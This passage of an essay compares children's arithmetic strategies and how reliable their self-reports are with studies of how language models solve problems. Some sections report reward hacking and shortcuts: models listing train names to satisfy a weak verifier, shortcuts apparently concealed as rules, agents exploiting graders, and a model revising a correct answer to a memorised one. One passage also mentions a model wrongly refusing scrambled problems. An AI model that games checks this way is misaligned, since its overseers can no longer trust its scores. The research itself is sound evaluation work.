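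Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One activates when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Suppose that a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of numbers from 140 to 165. None of the three identifies the answer alone, but 158 is the only number whose score all three raise. Nikankin and colleagues call this kind of mechanism a "bag of heuristics". They matched 91% of the important neurons in Llama3-8B to at least one pattern they had defined, such as a range of results or an even first number.

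They then switched off all the neurons for one pattern at a time. Accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and usually fell less on other problems. The model could still answer many of the affected problems because other patterns also supported the correct answer. On average, more of the neurons matched the problems the model got wrong than those it got right, but together they gave the correct answer slightly less support.

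This is good evidence that many partial rules work at once, but weaker evidence that the researchers' list of patterns is the right one. They counted a neuron as a match if its strongest responses overlapped enough with the problems that a pattern predicts, and one neuron could match several patterns. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the patterns because they could recognise them.

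Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something closer to a single procedure. They studied three models, two of which, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. They found that the models represent a number partly by its size and partly by its position on several dials, with 2, 5, 10 and 100 positions. For 27 + 38, turning the ten-position dial 8 places from 7 gives 5, the last digit of the answer, and turning the hundred-position dial 38 places from 27 gives 65.

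On a dial with *T* positions, the number *a* lies at the angle 2π*a*/*T*, which the model stores as a cosine and a sine. Four dials therefore need eight values, and the number's size is the ninth. To test whether GPT-J uses these values, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a problem with the wrong first number, then replaced its internal representation of that number with one rebuilt from the right number's nine values. This raised the score of the right answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied the complete representation. A representation rebuilt from nine powers of the number raised the score by only 3.09.

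They also found that GPT-J's middle layers build up the dial positions of the sum and its later layers turn these into an answer. It remains unclear how the models calculate the sum's positions from those of the two numbers. They could use an identity such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not find it in the network. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the dials may be only one of several methods the models use together. The evidence for the dials was weaker in Llama3.1-8B, which was by far the best of the three models at adding.

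The two accounts can both be true of the same model, although their titles seem to conflict. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 is described as a heuristic in one account and as reading the ten-position dial in the other. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features like these, but only as part of the mechanism. The experiments also establish different things. Switching off the heuristic neurons shows that a model needs them, while rebuilding a number from its dial positions shows that those positions carry most of the information the model uses.

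Neither experiment found a model switching between procedures from one problem to the next, as Siegler's children did. But both tested fairly small models that had not gone through RLVR and had to answer in a single token, without writing a reasoning trace. A reasoning model can write a sum in columns and carry the digits, which is a distinct procedure even if it gets each column's total from a bag of heuristics. Similarly, a child who adds in columns uses one written method whether she remembers 7 + 8 or counts it out. A solver can therefore have distinct strategies at the level of written steps and a blend of mechanisms within each step.

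### What a strategy label can mean

A child who used graded weighting with an α of 0.85, and answered "level" whenever the result was within 0.1 of zero, would give the same answers as Rule II on all 625 problems for a scale with up to five weights and five pegs on each side. One extra weight counts for 0.85, while the greatest possible difference in distance, four pegs, counts for only 0.6, so she would always choose the side with more weights. When the weights are equal, a difference of one peg counts for 0.15, which is above the 0.1 cutoff, so she would choose the side with the greater distance.

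On a longer beam, with three weights at distance 1 on the left and two weights at distance 8 on the right, the result is 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 7 = −0.2, so she correctly predicts that the right side will go down. A child who really follows Rule II would choose the left, because it has more weights. The two children would give the same answer to every problem on the five-peg scale, so no test on that scale could have told them apart by their answers.

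If the mechanism is a blend, "she uses Rule II" can still accurately summarise her behaviour on a stated set of problems. The summary supports predictions about similar problems, but extending it to a longer beam is a guess that needs its own test. Likewise, a 94% probability of Rule II does not mean there is a 94% chance that her mind contains that rule.

The label "copied" has the same limits for a language model. A model may derive an answer but keep it only if it matches a leaked number, as in the problem about pupils who take maths. The answer then seems to depend on both the derivation and the leak, so neither "solved" nor "copied" describes it fully. It would be more exact to state how often the model's answers change on a given set of problems when the leaked number changes.

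## Altered problems that expose a model's shortcut

A researcher who suspects that a model is copying a leaked number can change the number and see whether the model's answer changes to match. Testing for other shortcuts takes more planning. The researcher has to list the strategies the model might be using, work out what answer each would give on a new problem, and change only the feature that makes those answers differ. Siegler chose his balance scale problems in much the same way.

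### Separating recall from reasoning

Suppose a model was trained on this problem: "Anna has 3 apples and buys 6 more. How many does she have?" If it answers 9, it may have added the numbers or remembered the answer. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes two ways to change a problem so that recall and reasoning should lead to different results.

| Change to the problem | If the model recalls | If the model reasons |
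|---|---|---|
| Anna buys 7 apples instead of 6 | 9, the old answer | 10 |
| Same problem in different words | May fail | 9 |

The first change is usually more informative because a model that relies on recall should make one particular mistake, whereas a model can fail on a paraphrase for many reasons.

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea on a large scale by turning school-level maths problems into templates. *ReverseMath* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead reverses the problem by stating the old answer as a fact and asking for one of the original numbers, as in "Anna has 3 apples, buys some more and now has 9. How many did she buy?" The correct answer is now 6, but a model that relies on memory may still answer 9.

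The 20 models tested gave the old answer to between 0.2% and 2.9% of these reversed problems, depending on the benchmark. The rate tended to be higher for older benchmarks, which the models are more likely to have seen in training. One model correctly calculated −1, wrote that a number of feet cannot be negative, and then changed its calculation to get 20, the old answer.

Even this kind of mistake doesn't prove recall, because the reversed problem states the old answer and a model that misreads the question may repeat it. Zhao and colleagues also tried a cruder version that kept the original question and added a second one. On one set of school-level problems, the models gave the old answer 5.7% of the time with this version and 1.4% of the time with the natural wording. Some of the models were probably answering the first question.

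### Renaming the trains

Helff and colleagues use eastbound and westbound trains in a test they call Isomorphic Perturbation Testing. Their smallest example has two trains. "Isomorphic" means the altered task has the same logical structure as the original.

| | Original task | Renamed copy |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | train0 has a red car, train1 has a blue car | t1 has a red car, t2 has a blue car |
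| Correct directions | train0 east, train1 west | t1 east, t2 west |
| "A train is eastbound if it has a red car" | Passes | Passes |
| "train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound" | Passes | Fails |

The rule mentions only colour, which stays the same, while the list gives no direction for t1. Helff and colleagues count an output as a shortcut if it accounts for every train in the original task but not in the copy. They don't compare outputs with a reference answer, because the same rule can be written in many ways.

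Because the test reuses the model's output, a general rule can't fail by chance. However, the test can miss a list that identifies trains by description instead of by name. A model could write that a train is eastbound if it has a red car with two wheels, or a long blue car, or a short green one, and so on until it has covered every eastbound train in the problem. That output would pass both checks but might be useless for new trains.

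Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty. They found no shortcuts in eight models that they believe were not trained with RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three Ministral models. GPT-5 mini, which they believe was trained with RLVR, produced no shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. All the models together produced 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones.

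Some outputs were plain lists of trains. Others were phrased as rules but defined an eastbound train as one that has any of several individually named cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may encourage models to conceal what they are doing. A less worrying explanation is that models that had only names phrased them as a rule because the prompt asked for one.

A weak verifier can greatly overstate a model's performance on the hardest 250 tasks. The last column counts both shortcuts and genuine solutions, which is the score a model would get from a verifier that checks only the directions of the original trains.

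| Model | Genuinely solved | Shortcuts | Score from the weak verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 30% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 77% |

The weak verifier would rank GPT-5 nano first, although that model solved almost none of these tasks. The verifier would also rank GPT-5 below both smaller models.

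### Changing only the verifier

The difference between model families is weak evidence that RLVR causes these shortcuts. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained its models, so Helff and colleagues had to guess which ones were trained with RLVR. The models also differ in size and training data. GPT-5 nano alone produced 368 of the roughly 500 shortcuts. About half of the outputs from two of the three Ministral models were not valid programs, so those models had fewer chances to pass either check.

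Not all models trained with RLVR produced shortcuts. The 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo-3, an open model family with a published training method, produced none. Olmo-3.1, which had more RLVR, produced 13 in 1,000 tasks. This is consistent with shortcuts emerging as training continues, though the number is small.

Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo-3 model, taken from before its RLVR stage, on the train tasks for about 500 steps, changing only the verifier. One copy earned its reward on the original trains and the other on the renamed ones. The researchers scored both copies with both verifiers throughout training.

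For the copy with the weak verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. Then the score on the original trains kept rising while the score on the renamed trains levelled off. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. For the other copy, the gap stayed close to zero.

This is strong evidence that the weak verifier caused the shortcuts in this model, since nothing else differed between the runs. It also shows that RLVR need not produce shortcuts if the verifier rejects them. It doesn't establish that GPT-5 mini learned its shortcuts in the same way, or that larger models would respond similarly. All the evidence also comes from one kind of task, in which listing the examples is an unusually easy way to satisfy the verifier, and most maths problems have no equivalent shortcut.

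### Shortcuts after long reasoning

Methods such as TRACE look for answers that need little reasoning. Listing the eastbound trains needs almost none, because the prompt already gives their directions. Yet GPT-5 mini never listed them at low effort, when it used about 1,200 tokens per task, and listed them most often at high effort, when it used about 13,100. The tasks were the same at each effort level, so harder tasks can't explain the increase.

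One explanation is that the model first looks for a rule and lists the trains only when it fails to find one. Similarly, a child who copies only after trying to solve a sum would take longest on the answers she copied, so an observer who took speed as a sign of copying would suspect the wrong answers.

This could also defeat TRACE. If researchers cut such a trace short while the model was still looking for a rule, the model would probably offer a bad rule and earn no reward. It would earn the reward only near the end of the trace, as a model that solves the problem honestly does. Helff and colleagues could not check this for the GPT-5 models because they had no access to those models' reasoning traces.

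Extra effort also helped GPT-5 mini solve more tasks properly, so long reasoning alone isn't a sign of a shortcut. Evidence from other settings is mixed. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026), asking for written reasoning strengthened internal signs of reward hacking (earning a reward in an unintended way) in partly misaligned Llama and Falcon models, but the effect was weaker or reversed in Qwen models.

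*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. Agents exploited the grading more often on tasks with more steps, and the increase was steeper for models trained mainly with reinforcement learning. But the rate jumped at five steps, when the tasks first include work that the grader recomputes or checks against hidden data, so the kind of step explains part of the increase. Completing more steps is also different from reasoning longer about one problem.

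In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) also found that shortcuts were more common on harder problems, in this case in science and maths. They used a panel of language models to flag solutions that replaced the intended reasoning with guessing, numerical search or an unproved pattern. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. It agreed with human experts on about 75% of a sample of hard problems, so the trend is more reliable than the exact figures.

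Many of these solutions may not be fragile shortcuts. In one problem, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tested nearby numbers until the product matched. A number has only one prime factorisation, so a match confirms the answer, and the same search would work for other products of this kind. The method is therefore robust, although Ren and colleagues object that it avoids the number theory the problem was meant to test.

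Ren and colleagues also told three models not to use such methods and to admit when they could not solve a problem rigorously. This resembles the restricted rounds in the choice/no-choice method. Under the strictest instructions, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. Correct answers that the panel flagged fell from 6.8% of all problems to 2.0%, but correct answers without a flag also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%.

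### A simple rule for theory-of-mind questions

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. Tests often use stories in which someone moves an object while others are out of the room. A second-order question is about what one person thinks another believes, and higher-order questions add more people to the chain.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, became suspicious when a model they had trained did better on harder questions. On the Hi-ToM question set, it scored above 95% on third- and fourth-order questions but only 89.5% on first- and second-order ones. They found that always answering with where the object was when the first person in the chain left the room gives the correct answer to 95% of all the questions, and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones.

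An invented story shows how to test for it. Anna, Ben and Carl are in a kitchen with beans in a crate. Anna leaves, Carl moves the beans to an envelope, and then Ben leaves. The question is where Anna thinks Ben believes the beans are. The correct answer is the crate, because she doesn't know about the move. The rule also gives the crate, because the beans were there when she left.

We can swap Anna and Ben in the story but keep the question. Ben now leaves first, and Anna watches Carl move the beans before she leaves. She knows that Ben missed the move, so the correct answer is still the crate. But the beans were in the envelope when she left, so a model that follows the rule will wrongly answer "the envelope", even though it gets the first story right.

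Zhong and colleagues developed a procedure for finding such rules. They show a language model a small sample of questions and ask it to suggest shortcuts, such as always choosing the place where the object was last seen. They write each suggestion as a program and run it on other questions. A shortcut counts if it beats both random guessing and always giving the most common answer by at least 20 percentage points. They also measure how well surface features, such as the length of an answer option, predict the correct option. Four of the eight data sets they examined failed at least one of these checks.

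A model won't necessarily take a shortcut that a data set allows, so they also trained models on one of the four, ExploreToM. RLVR raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ExploreToM from 62.0% to 94.3%, but its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 43.6% to 35.3%. Hi-ToM is a poor test of theory of mind, though, since a simple rule can answer nearly all of its questions. The result shows that the training produced a narrow skill, but not which strategy the model learned.

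### Why accuracy can fall without a shortcut

A model may do worse on altered problems because they are harder, not because it used a shortcut on the originals. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by making two versions of each of 279 competition problems. The original method still works on the first version, but the second needs a different and harder one. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the first version and 78.5% on the second. Its score on the first version gives no sign that it had memorised particular numbers. Its lower score on the second could come from either overuse of familiar methods or the extra difficulty.

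Wrong answers can help decide between the two. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are picked at random, and the task is to find the probability that those three sit together. Of the 120 possible groups, 10 are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the harder version, the three people present in a particular order, and consecutive presenters must sit next to each other. Of the 720 possible ordered selections, 20 qualify, so the answer is 1/36.

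Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the altered problem in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten failures, it treated the problem as if it were the original. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 of o1-mini's errors across the harder problems and attributed only eight (40%) to similar overuse of old assumptions or methods. The rest were ordinary mistakes.

*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) also compared shallow and deep changes, using problems from the Putnam competition for university students. Renaming the variables lowered the models' accuracy only slightly. Rewriting the core of the problem lowered OpenAI o3's accuracy from 51.5% to 38.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 78.4% to 63.5%. The small effect of renaming shows that the models were not just matching the original symbols, but the larger drop has the same two possible explanations as in Huang and colleagues'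 study.

Accuracy on altered problems may also fall because the wording is unfamiliar. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) kept the maths in AIME problems the same but scrambled the text in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order or writing the letters in a zigzag. In nearly every case they told the models how to decode it. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about 50% for some open models. Some of the scrambling breaks words into single letters, which language models handle badly. When a model fails to decode the text, its answer doesn't show how it would solve the problem.

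Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy fell by 52%, but mostly because the model refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attack. Someone who looked only at accuracy could have concluded that Claude reasons much less robustly than GPT-5.4.

Leaked test items can also make the original score too high. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined a Qwen model after RLVR with rewards that did not favour correct answers. The model's accuracy rose on MATH-500, an older benchmark that had probably leaked into its training data, but not on LiveMathBench, the leak-free control. If a model has memorised some test answers, its score will fall when researchers change the problems. The drop is a good reason to distrust the original score, but the model may still solve new problems soundly.

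Finally, models don't give the same answer every time, and some scoring methods magnify the effect of this. In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) changed the numbers in competition problems to create up to five versions of each, and they recommend giving credit only if the model solves every version. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each version, whatever the numbers are, its chance of solving all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Its score would drop from 80% to 33% even though the new numbers didn't make the problem any harder for it.

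Light-R1, a model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 40.8% on the 2024 AIME problems and 23.8% on the altered ones under the strict rule. Its average accuracy across the versions was 40.6%, almost the same as on the original problems. The drop under the strict rule shows that the model is inconsistent, but it is not evidence that the model memorised the original numbers.

Counting both the problems a model solves only in the original wording and those it solves only in the new wording is a better guard against noise. If a model has a 70% chance of solving each of 100 problems in either wording, it should solve about 21 only in the original and about 21 only in the new one. Without the second count, the first would look like evidence that the rewording hurt the model. *MathAdv* (2026) made this comparison for models that write formal proofs. Most of the models solved more problems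 only in the original form than only in an equivalent rewrite. That imbalance is evidence that wording matters, although the numbers of problems were small.

### Reinforcement learning and imitation

The main alternative to RLVR is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Several studies have found that it produces more fragile models than reinforcement learning does. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), models trained with outcome rewards could handle new rules and unfamiliar images, while models trained only by imitation did poorly on them. Some imitation training before reinforcement learning was still useful, because it taught the models to produce answers in a stable format.

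*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested separate skills, including calculation, listing all possible cases and finding errors. Reinforcement learning kept these skills fairly balanced, while imitation tended to improve one or two and push others below the level of the untrained model.

Yao and colleagues' results suggest something similar, despite their warnings about reinforcement learning. On altered problems from the AMC, an easier competition than AIME, the average accuracy of an untuned Qwen model was 38.5% lower than on the originals. Five models of the same size trained with reinforcement learning lost between 2.6% and 17.0%. However, one of the five lost more than the untuned model on the 2024 AIME problems.

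Zhong and colleagues tested robustness by making small changes to stories in theory-of-mind data sets that had passed their checks. The changes, such as replacing "like" with "dislike", reversed the correct answer. On two data sets, the changes lowered accuracy by 17 and 14 percentage points for models trained by imitation, but by only 8 and 5 for models trained with RLVR. RLVR also did better than imitation when models were trained on first-order questions and tested on second-order ones, with 74.3% accuracy compared with 65.3% on one of the data sets.

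However, the RLVR models in these comparisons wrote out their reasoning, while the imitation models gave only an answer. When Zhong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with RLVR but without written reasoning, it scored 78.7% on the unaltered stories in one data set, below the 83.1% for imitation. With written reasoning, the RLVR model scored 89.1%. The advantage therefore came from combining RLVR with written reasoning, and the comparison doesn't show how well a model would do if it learned to imitate good written reasoning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) notes that small models trained to imitate a stronger model can sometimes reason better than models trained with reinforcement learning.

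These findings are compatible with the shortcuts that Helff and colleagues found. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns the reward, so the result depends on which strategies the verifier and the training problems allow. Zhong and colleagues found that RLVR with written reasoning produced the more robust model on data sets without an obvious shortcut, but on ExploreToM both training methods led to high scores that did not transfer. Chen and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that adding training problems of the same kind may not help, because a shortcut that works on the old problems will usually work on the new ones.

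## Children's reports and the strategies they leave out

Altering a problem can expose a strategy only if somebody has already thought of that strategy. Asking children how they solved the problem avoids this limit, because a child may describe a method nobody had thought of. Groen distrusted such descriptions, and psychologists now divide his doubts into whether a report matches the strategy the child used (veridicality) and whether asking for the report changes how the child solves the problem (reactivity).

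A child's report can be inaccurate even if asking for it didn't change the child's method, and the reverse can also happen. A girl who counts on her fingers under the table and then says "I just knew it" has given a false report, but being asked did not change how she solved the problem. Another girl would normally remember that 3 + 6 is 9, but when a researcher asks her to think aloud, she counts it out so that she has something to say. Her report is accurate, but it describes a method she wouldn't otherwise have used.

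### What a solver is able to report

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that psychologists should treat what people say about their thinking as data, like solution times, and should have a theory of how people produce it. In their own theory, short-term memory holds the few things people are attending to, perhaps four at a time, and people can report these directly. They lose most of them as their attention moves on, but some reach long-term memory, and people may be able to retrieve those later, with gaps and errors.

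One of their examples is an adult who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head. At different moments she has to keep in mind the 7, the 3 she carries, the intermediate product 315 and finally 765, so she can describe a series of steps. When she adds 3 and 4, she retrieves the answer from memory and is aware only of the two numbers, the plus sign and the 7, so "I just knew it" is a complete report.

Practice has a similar effect. As people repeat a procedure, it becomes automatic, typically about ten times as fast, and its intermediate results stop passing through short-term memory. A beginner can therefore sometimes describe a method that an expert can't.

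The theory also predicts when asking people to report their thinking will change it. Saying aloud what she is already attending to should slow a person down a little but not change her method. Asking her to explain or justify each step is more likely to change it, because she has to attend to things she would otherwise have ignored.

Researchers should therefore ask during the task or immediately afterwards, and about the problem the person has just solved. Someone asked "How did you do these?" at the end of a long session may make up a general theory of her own behaviour. The wording also matters, because a child who says yes to "Did you count on from the larger number?" may simply be agreeing. If she says without prompting that she started at 6 and went 7, 8, 9, the details are harder to explain unless she remembers them.

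Some evidence that reports can't be trusted turned out to come from how researchers had counted. In one experiment, by Verplanck and Oskamp, people sorted illustrated cards into two piles and said which rule they were following. When the experimenters rewarded correct placement, people placed 71.8% of the cards correctly but stated a correct or closely related rule on only 48.4% of trials. They seemed to know more than they could say. However, someone with no idea of the rule still picks the right pile half the time. If people knew the right pile on a share *k* of trials and guessed on the rest, then

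*k* + (1 − *k*) / 2 = 0.718

which gives *k* = 43.6%, slightly less than the share of trials on which they stated a good rule. Dulany and O'Connell, who repeated the experiment in 1963, found that people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

Ericsson and Simon accept that reports are often incomplete. According to the Carnegie Foundation's *The Think-Aloud Protocol* (2007), they compared listening to someone think aloud to watching a dolphin that surfaces only now and then, so the observer has to infer the rest of its path. They also quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who thought a think-aloud record was reliable "only for what it positively contains". On this view, a child who says she counted probably did, but children may also count without mentioning it.

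### Why people misreport causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the case against reports in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, arguing that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. When someone explains what influenced her, she relies on a theory about what usually influences people, not a memory of what happened. Her explanation will be right when the true cause is an obvious one, but an outsider with the same theory could have given it.

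In one study, they asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said it hadn't.

Their best example for problem solving dates from 1931, when Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord, set it swinging, and catch it while holding the other. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier also gave some people a useless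 hint before the real one, by twirling a weight on a cord. They all said the useless hint had helped them and the real one had not.

Ericsson and Simon replied that most of these studies asked people for things that had never been in their short-term memory. A shopper can't remember that she would have chosen differently if the stockings had been in another order, because she made no such comparison. In other studies, the researchers asked too late, or included so much background in the question that people could answer without remembering anything. They also pointed out that everyone in Maier's experiment who described reaching the solution in several steps reported a hint. The people who forgot it were those who said the idea had come all at once.

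This reply works well for the stockings but less well for the useless hint, since those people confidently named something else rather than simply forgetting what had helped them. A solver who can't remember what prompted an idea may fill the gap with a plausible story, and nobody could tell from the story that she had done so. Ericsson and Simon accept that people sometimes infer what they can't remember.

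The two papers conflict less over arithmetic than their titles suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and often know the intermediate results of their thinking, which is most of what a researcher wants to learn from a child who has just added 3 and 6. But both papers give reasons to doubt what she says about whether seeing her neighbour's 9 made her more confident in her own answer.

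### Checking children's reports of arithmetic

To test for reactivity, researchers can compare children who give reports with children who don't. Robinson (2001) did this in *The validity of verbal reports in children's subtraction* with pupils in grades 1, 3 and 5. One group solved simple subtraction problems without reporting, another described their method after each problem, and a third described it while they worked. If reporting changes the method, the groups' solution times or accuracy should differ. Robinson also tested veridicality and judged the reports broadly valid.

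Veridicality is harder to test because nobody can see the true strategy, so researchers compare the reports with other evidence. In Siegler's addition study, for example, the min model fitted children's times well only on the trials where they said they had counted on. *Standardized Assessment of Strategy Use and Working Memory in Early Mental Arithmetic* (2008) compared the child's report, an observer's judgment and the solution time for the same addition problems. The 59 children were in second and third grade, and 20 were low achievers in mathematics.

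The children and observers agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.948. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck. If *p* is the proportion of trials on which two people agree and *c* is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, then

kappa = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

If chance alone would produce agreement on half of the trials, for example, a kappa of 0.948 means agreement on 97.4%.

Solution times also distinguished remembering from counting, but less well (AUROC 0.82). They were less reliable for low achievers, although these children used much the same mix of strategies as the others. A researcher who relied on a single time limit would therefore misjudge low achievers' strategies more often, and could easily mistake those errors for a difference in how these children add.

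The high kappa is good evidence that children can describe their methods, at least when they count on their fingers or move their lips, but it is weaker evidence about silent counting. If a child counts quickly in her head and then says she remembered, the observer has seen no counting and will probably agree with her.

Agreement can also be much lower on other tasks. *Strategies Used by Puerto Rican Children in the Cognitive Assessment System* describes tests, including one in which children connect numbers and letters in order. Examiners saw every child scan the page for the next number or letter, but only 46% reported doing so. Most children also looked back at the last number or letter, and every child lifted her hand to see better, but no more than half reported any given strategy on this test. We would expect this from Ericsson and Simon's theory, because people seldom attend to their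 own eye and hand movements. A child who is counting, by contrast, has to attend to the numbers to keep her place.

Studies of adults' reports of how they do arithmetic have had mixed results. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, found that thinking aloud changed people's accuracy on two of four very different tasks. One was simple addition, where Ericsson and Simon's theory gives little reason to expect a change. When people reported afterwards, they forgot or made up a substantial amount in all four tasks. Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) showed that instructions can bias adults' reports of how they do simple arithmetic. If a researcher implies that most people remember the answers, or that most work them out, the reports tend to shift towards the method implied.

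A shift of this kind has two possible explanations. The instructions may have changed only what people said, which is a failure of veridicality, or they may have led people to solve the problems differently and report it truthfully, which is reactivity. Reports alone can't distinguish these explanations, but solution times can help. If adults who say they worked out the answers are no slower than adults who say they remembered them, the instructions have probably changed only the reports.

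### A method that children used before they reported it

Children may leave out a strategy they used, even when asked carefully right after each problem. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, showed this with problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child can add 5 to 18 and then subtract 5, or notice that the fives cancel and just say "18". Siegler calls the second method the shortcut strategy, but "direct method" is a better name, since it gives the right answer to every problem of the form *A* + *B* − *B*. It is fast and robust, unlike the shortcuts that models learn from a leaked answer.

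The solution time is also evidence of which method a child used. A second grader needs several seconds to add and subtract numbers like these, but hardly any time to repeat the first one. If she answers very quickly but says that she added and subtracted, her solution time is inconsistent with her report.

The participants were German second graders, who had one session a week for eight weeks. After every problem, the researchers asked how the child had solved it. They also checked video recordings for signs of calculation, such as counting on fingers. Siegler (2006), in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, gives the researchers' rules for classifying each trial.

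| Solution time | Visible behaviour | Child's report | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds or more | Fits adding and subtracting | Added and subtracted all three numbers | Computation |
| No fixed limit | Adds, but does not subtract step by step | Fits the behaviour | Negation |
| 4 seconds or less | No sign of calculation | Did not add or subtract | Direct method, reported |
| 4 seconds or less | No sign of calculation | Calculated the answer | Direct method, unreported |
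| More than 4 seconds | Often starts to add, then stops | Used the direct method | Computation, then direct method |

In negation, a child typically counts up *A* + *B* on her fingers, then puts down all the fingers for *B* at once and says *A*. She has partly grasped that the two *B*s cancel, but only after doing the addition.

An answer that takes six seconds falls between the two time limits. The child may have calculated quickly, though calculation typically takes longer. Only an answer within four seconds counts as evidence against a child's claim that she calculated.

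In the first session, 39 children solved ten problems of the form *A* + *B* − *B* and ten of the form *A* + *B* − *C*, such as 18 + 5 − 7, where nothing cancels. Eight children already used the direct method. Siegler and Stern randomly assigned the other 31 to blocked or mixed practice. In four of the later sessions, the blocked group received 20 problems that all cancelled, while the mixed group received ten of each form. In sessions 5 and 7, both groups received the same mixture as in the first session.

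Almost 90% of the children used the direct method before they first reported using it. The blocked group discovered it earlier and used it more. In the three trials just before their first report, children in that group used the method without reporting it 80% of the time, compared with 9% of trials across the whole experiment. A researcher who had only the children's reports would have dated the discovery too late and recorded several quick answers as slow calculations.

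These children's solution times make it unlikely that they had simply become fast at calculating. They averaged 12 seconds on the three trials before their first unreported use of the direct method, and less than 3 seconds on the trial itself. The short time on that trial is unsurprising, because a trial counted as unreported use only if it took 4 seconds or less. The 12-second average is more informative. If the children had been getting steadily faster at adding and subtracting, the three earlier trials would have taken perhaps 5 or 6 seconds.

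The children may also have known what they were doing but been unable to put it into words. In *Unconscious Insights*, a shorter account of the experiment, Siegler argues against this by noting that 80% of the children described the method within five trials of first using it. Their vocabulary can hardly have changed in a few minutes. But they may still have left the method out from habit or caution. A child who has truthfully said "I added and then I took away" many times may repeat it without thinking, or she may suspect that she was supposed to calculate. Siegler calls the early use unconscious, but "unreported" would cover all of these possibilities.

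The false reports are a problem for Duncker's advice. Besides leaving out the method they used, these children said that they had added and subtracted, and Duncker considered that kind of positive statement reliable. Ericsson and Simon could reply that noticing two equal numbers is so quick that it leaves little in memory to report, so the child infers what she must have done from what she usually does. Nisbett and Wilson would say much the same. But speed can't be the whole explanation, because most of the children soon reported the method even though it was still just as quick. In Siegler's later computer simulation of the discovery, a quick method becomes reportable only after enough use.

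The questions may also have affected the timing. Asking a child how she solved one problem may change how she solves the next. A girl who says that she added 5 and then took 5 away may notice, as she says it, that this was pointless. Siegler and Stern compared two kinds of practice, but they didn't compare children who had to explain themselves with children who didn't, so the experiment can't show how long the method would have gone unreported if nobody had asked.

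A child's accurate report of the method in one session was a poor guide to how she would start the next session a week later. Once children in the blocked group had reported the method, they used it consistently for the rest of that session. A week later, fewer than 35% of them used it on any of the first four problems, and most went back to calculating. By the end of the second session, more than 90% were using it again.

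### What the transfer problems revealed

In the last session, Siegler and Stern gave both groups new problems that looked like the old ones. The direct method works for some of these, such as 18 − 5 + 5, but not for others, such as 18 + 5 + 5, where the answer is 28. Children in the blocked group used it more often on both kinds, including the problems where it gives the wrong answer.

The practice problems help explain how this could happen. A child who answers 18 + 5 − 5 directly may be following any of at least three rules, and the table shows what each would produce.

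| Rule | 18 + 5 − 5 | 18 + 5 − 7 | 18 − 5 + 5 | 18 + 5 + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always say the first number | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Say the first number if the other two are equal, otherwise calculate | 18 | 16 | 18 | 18 |
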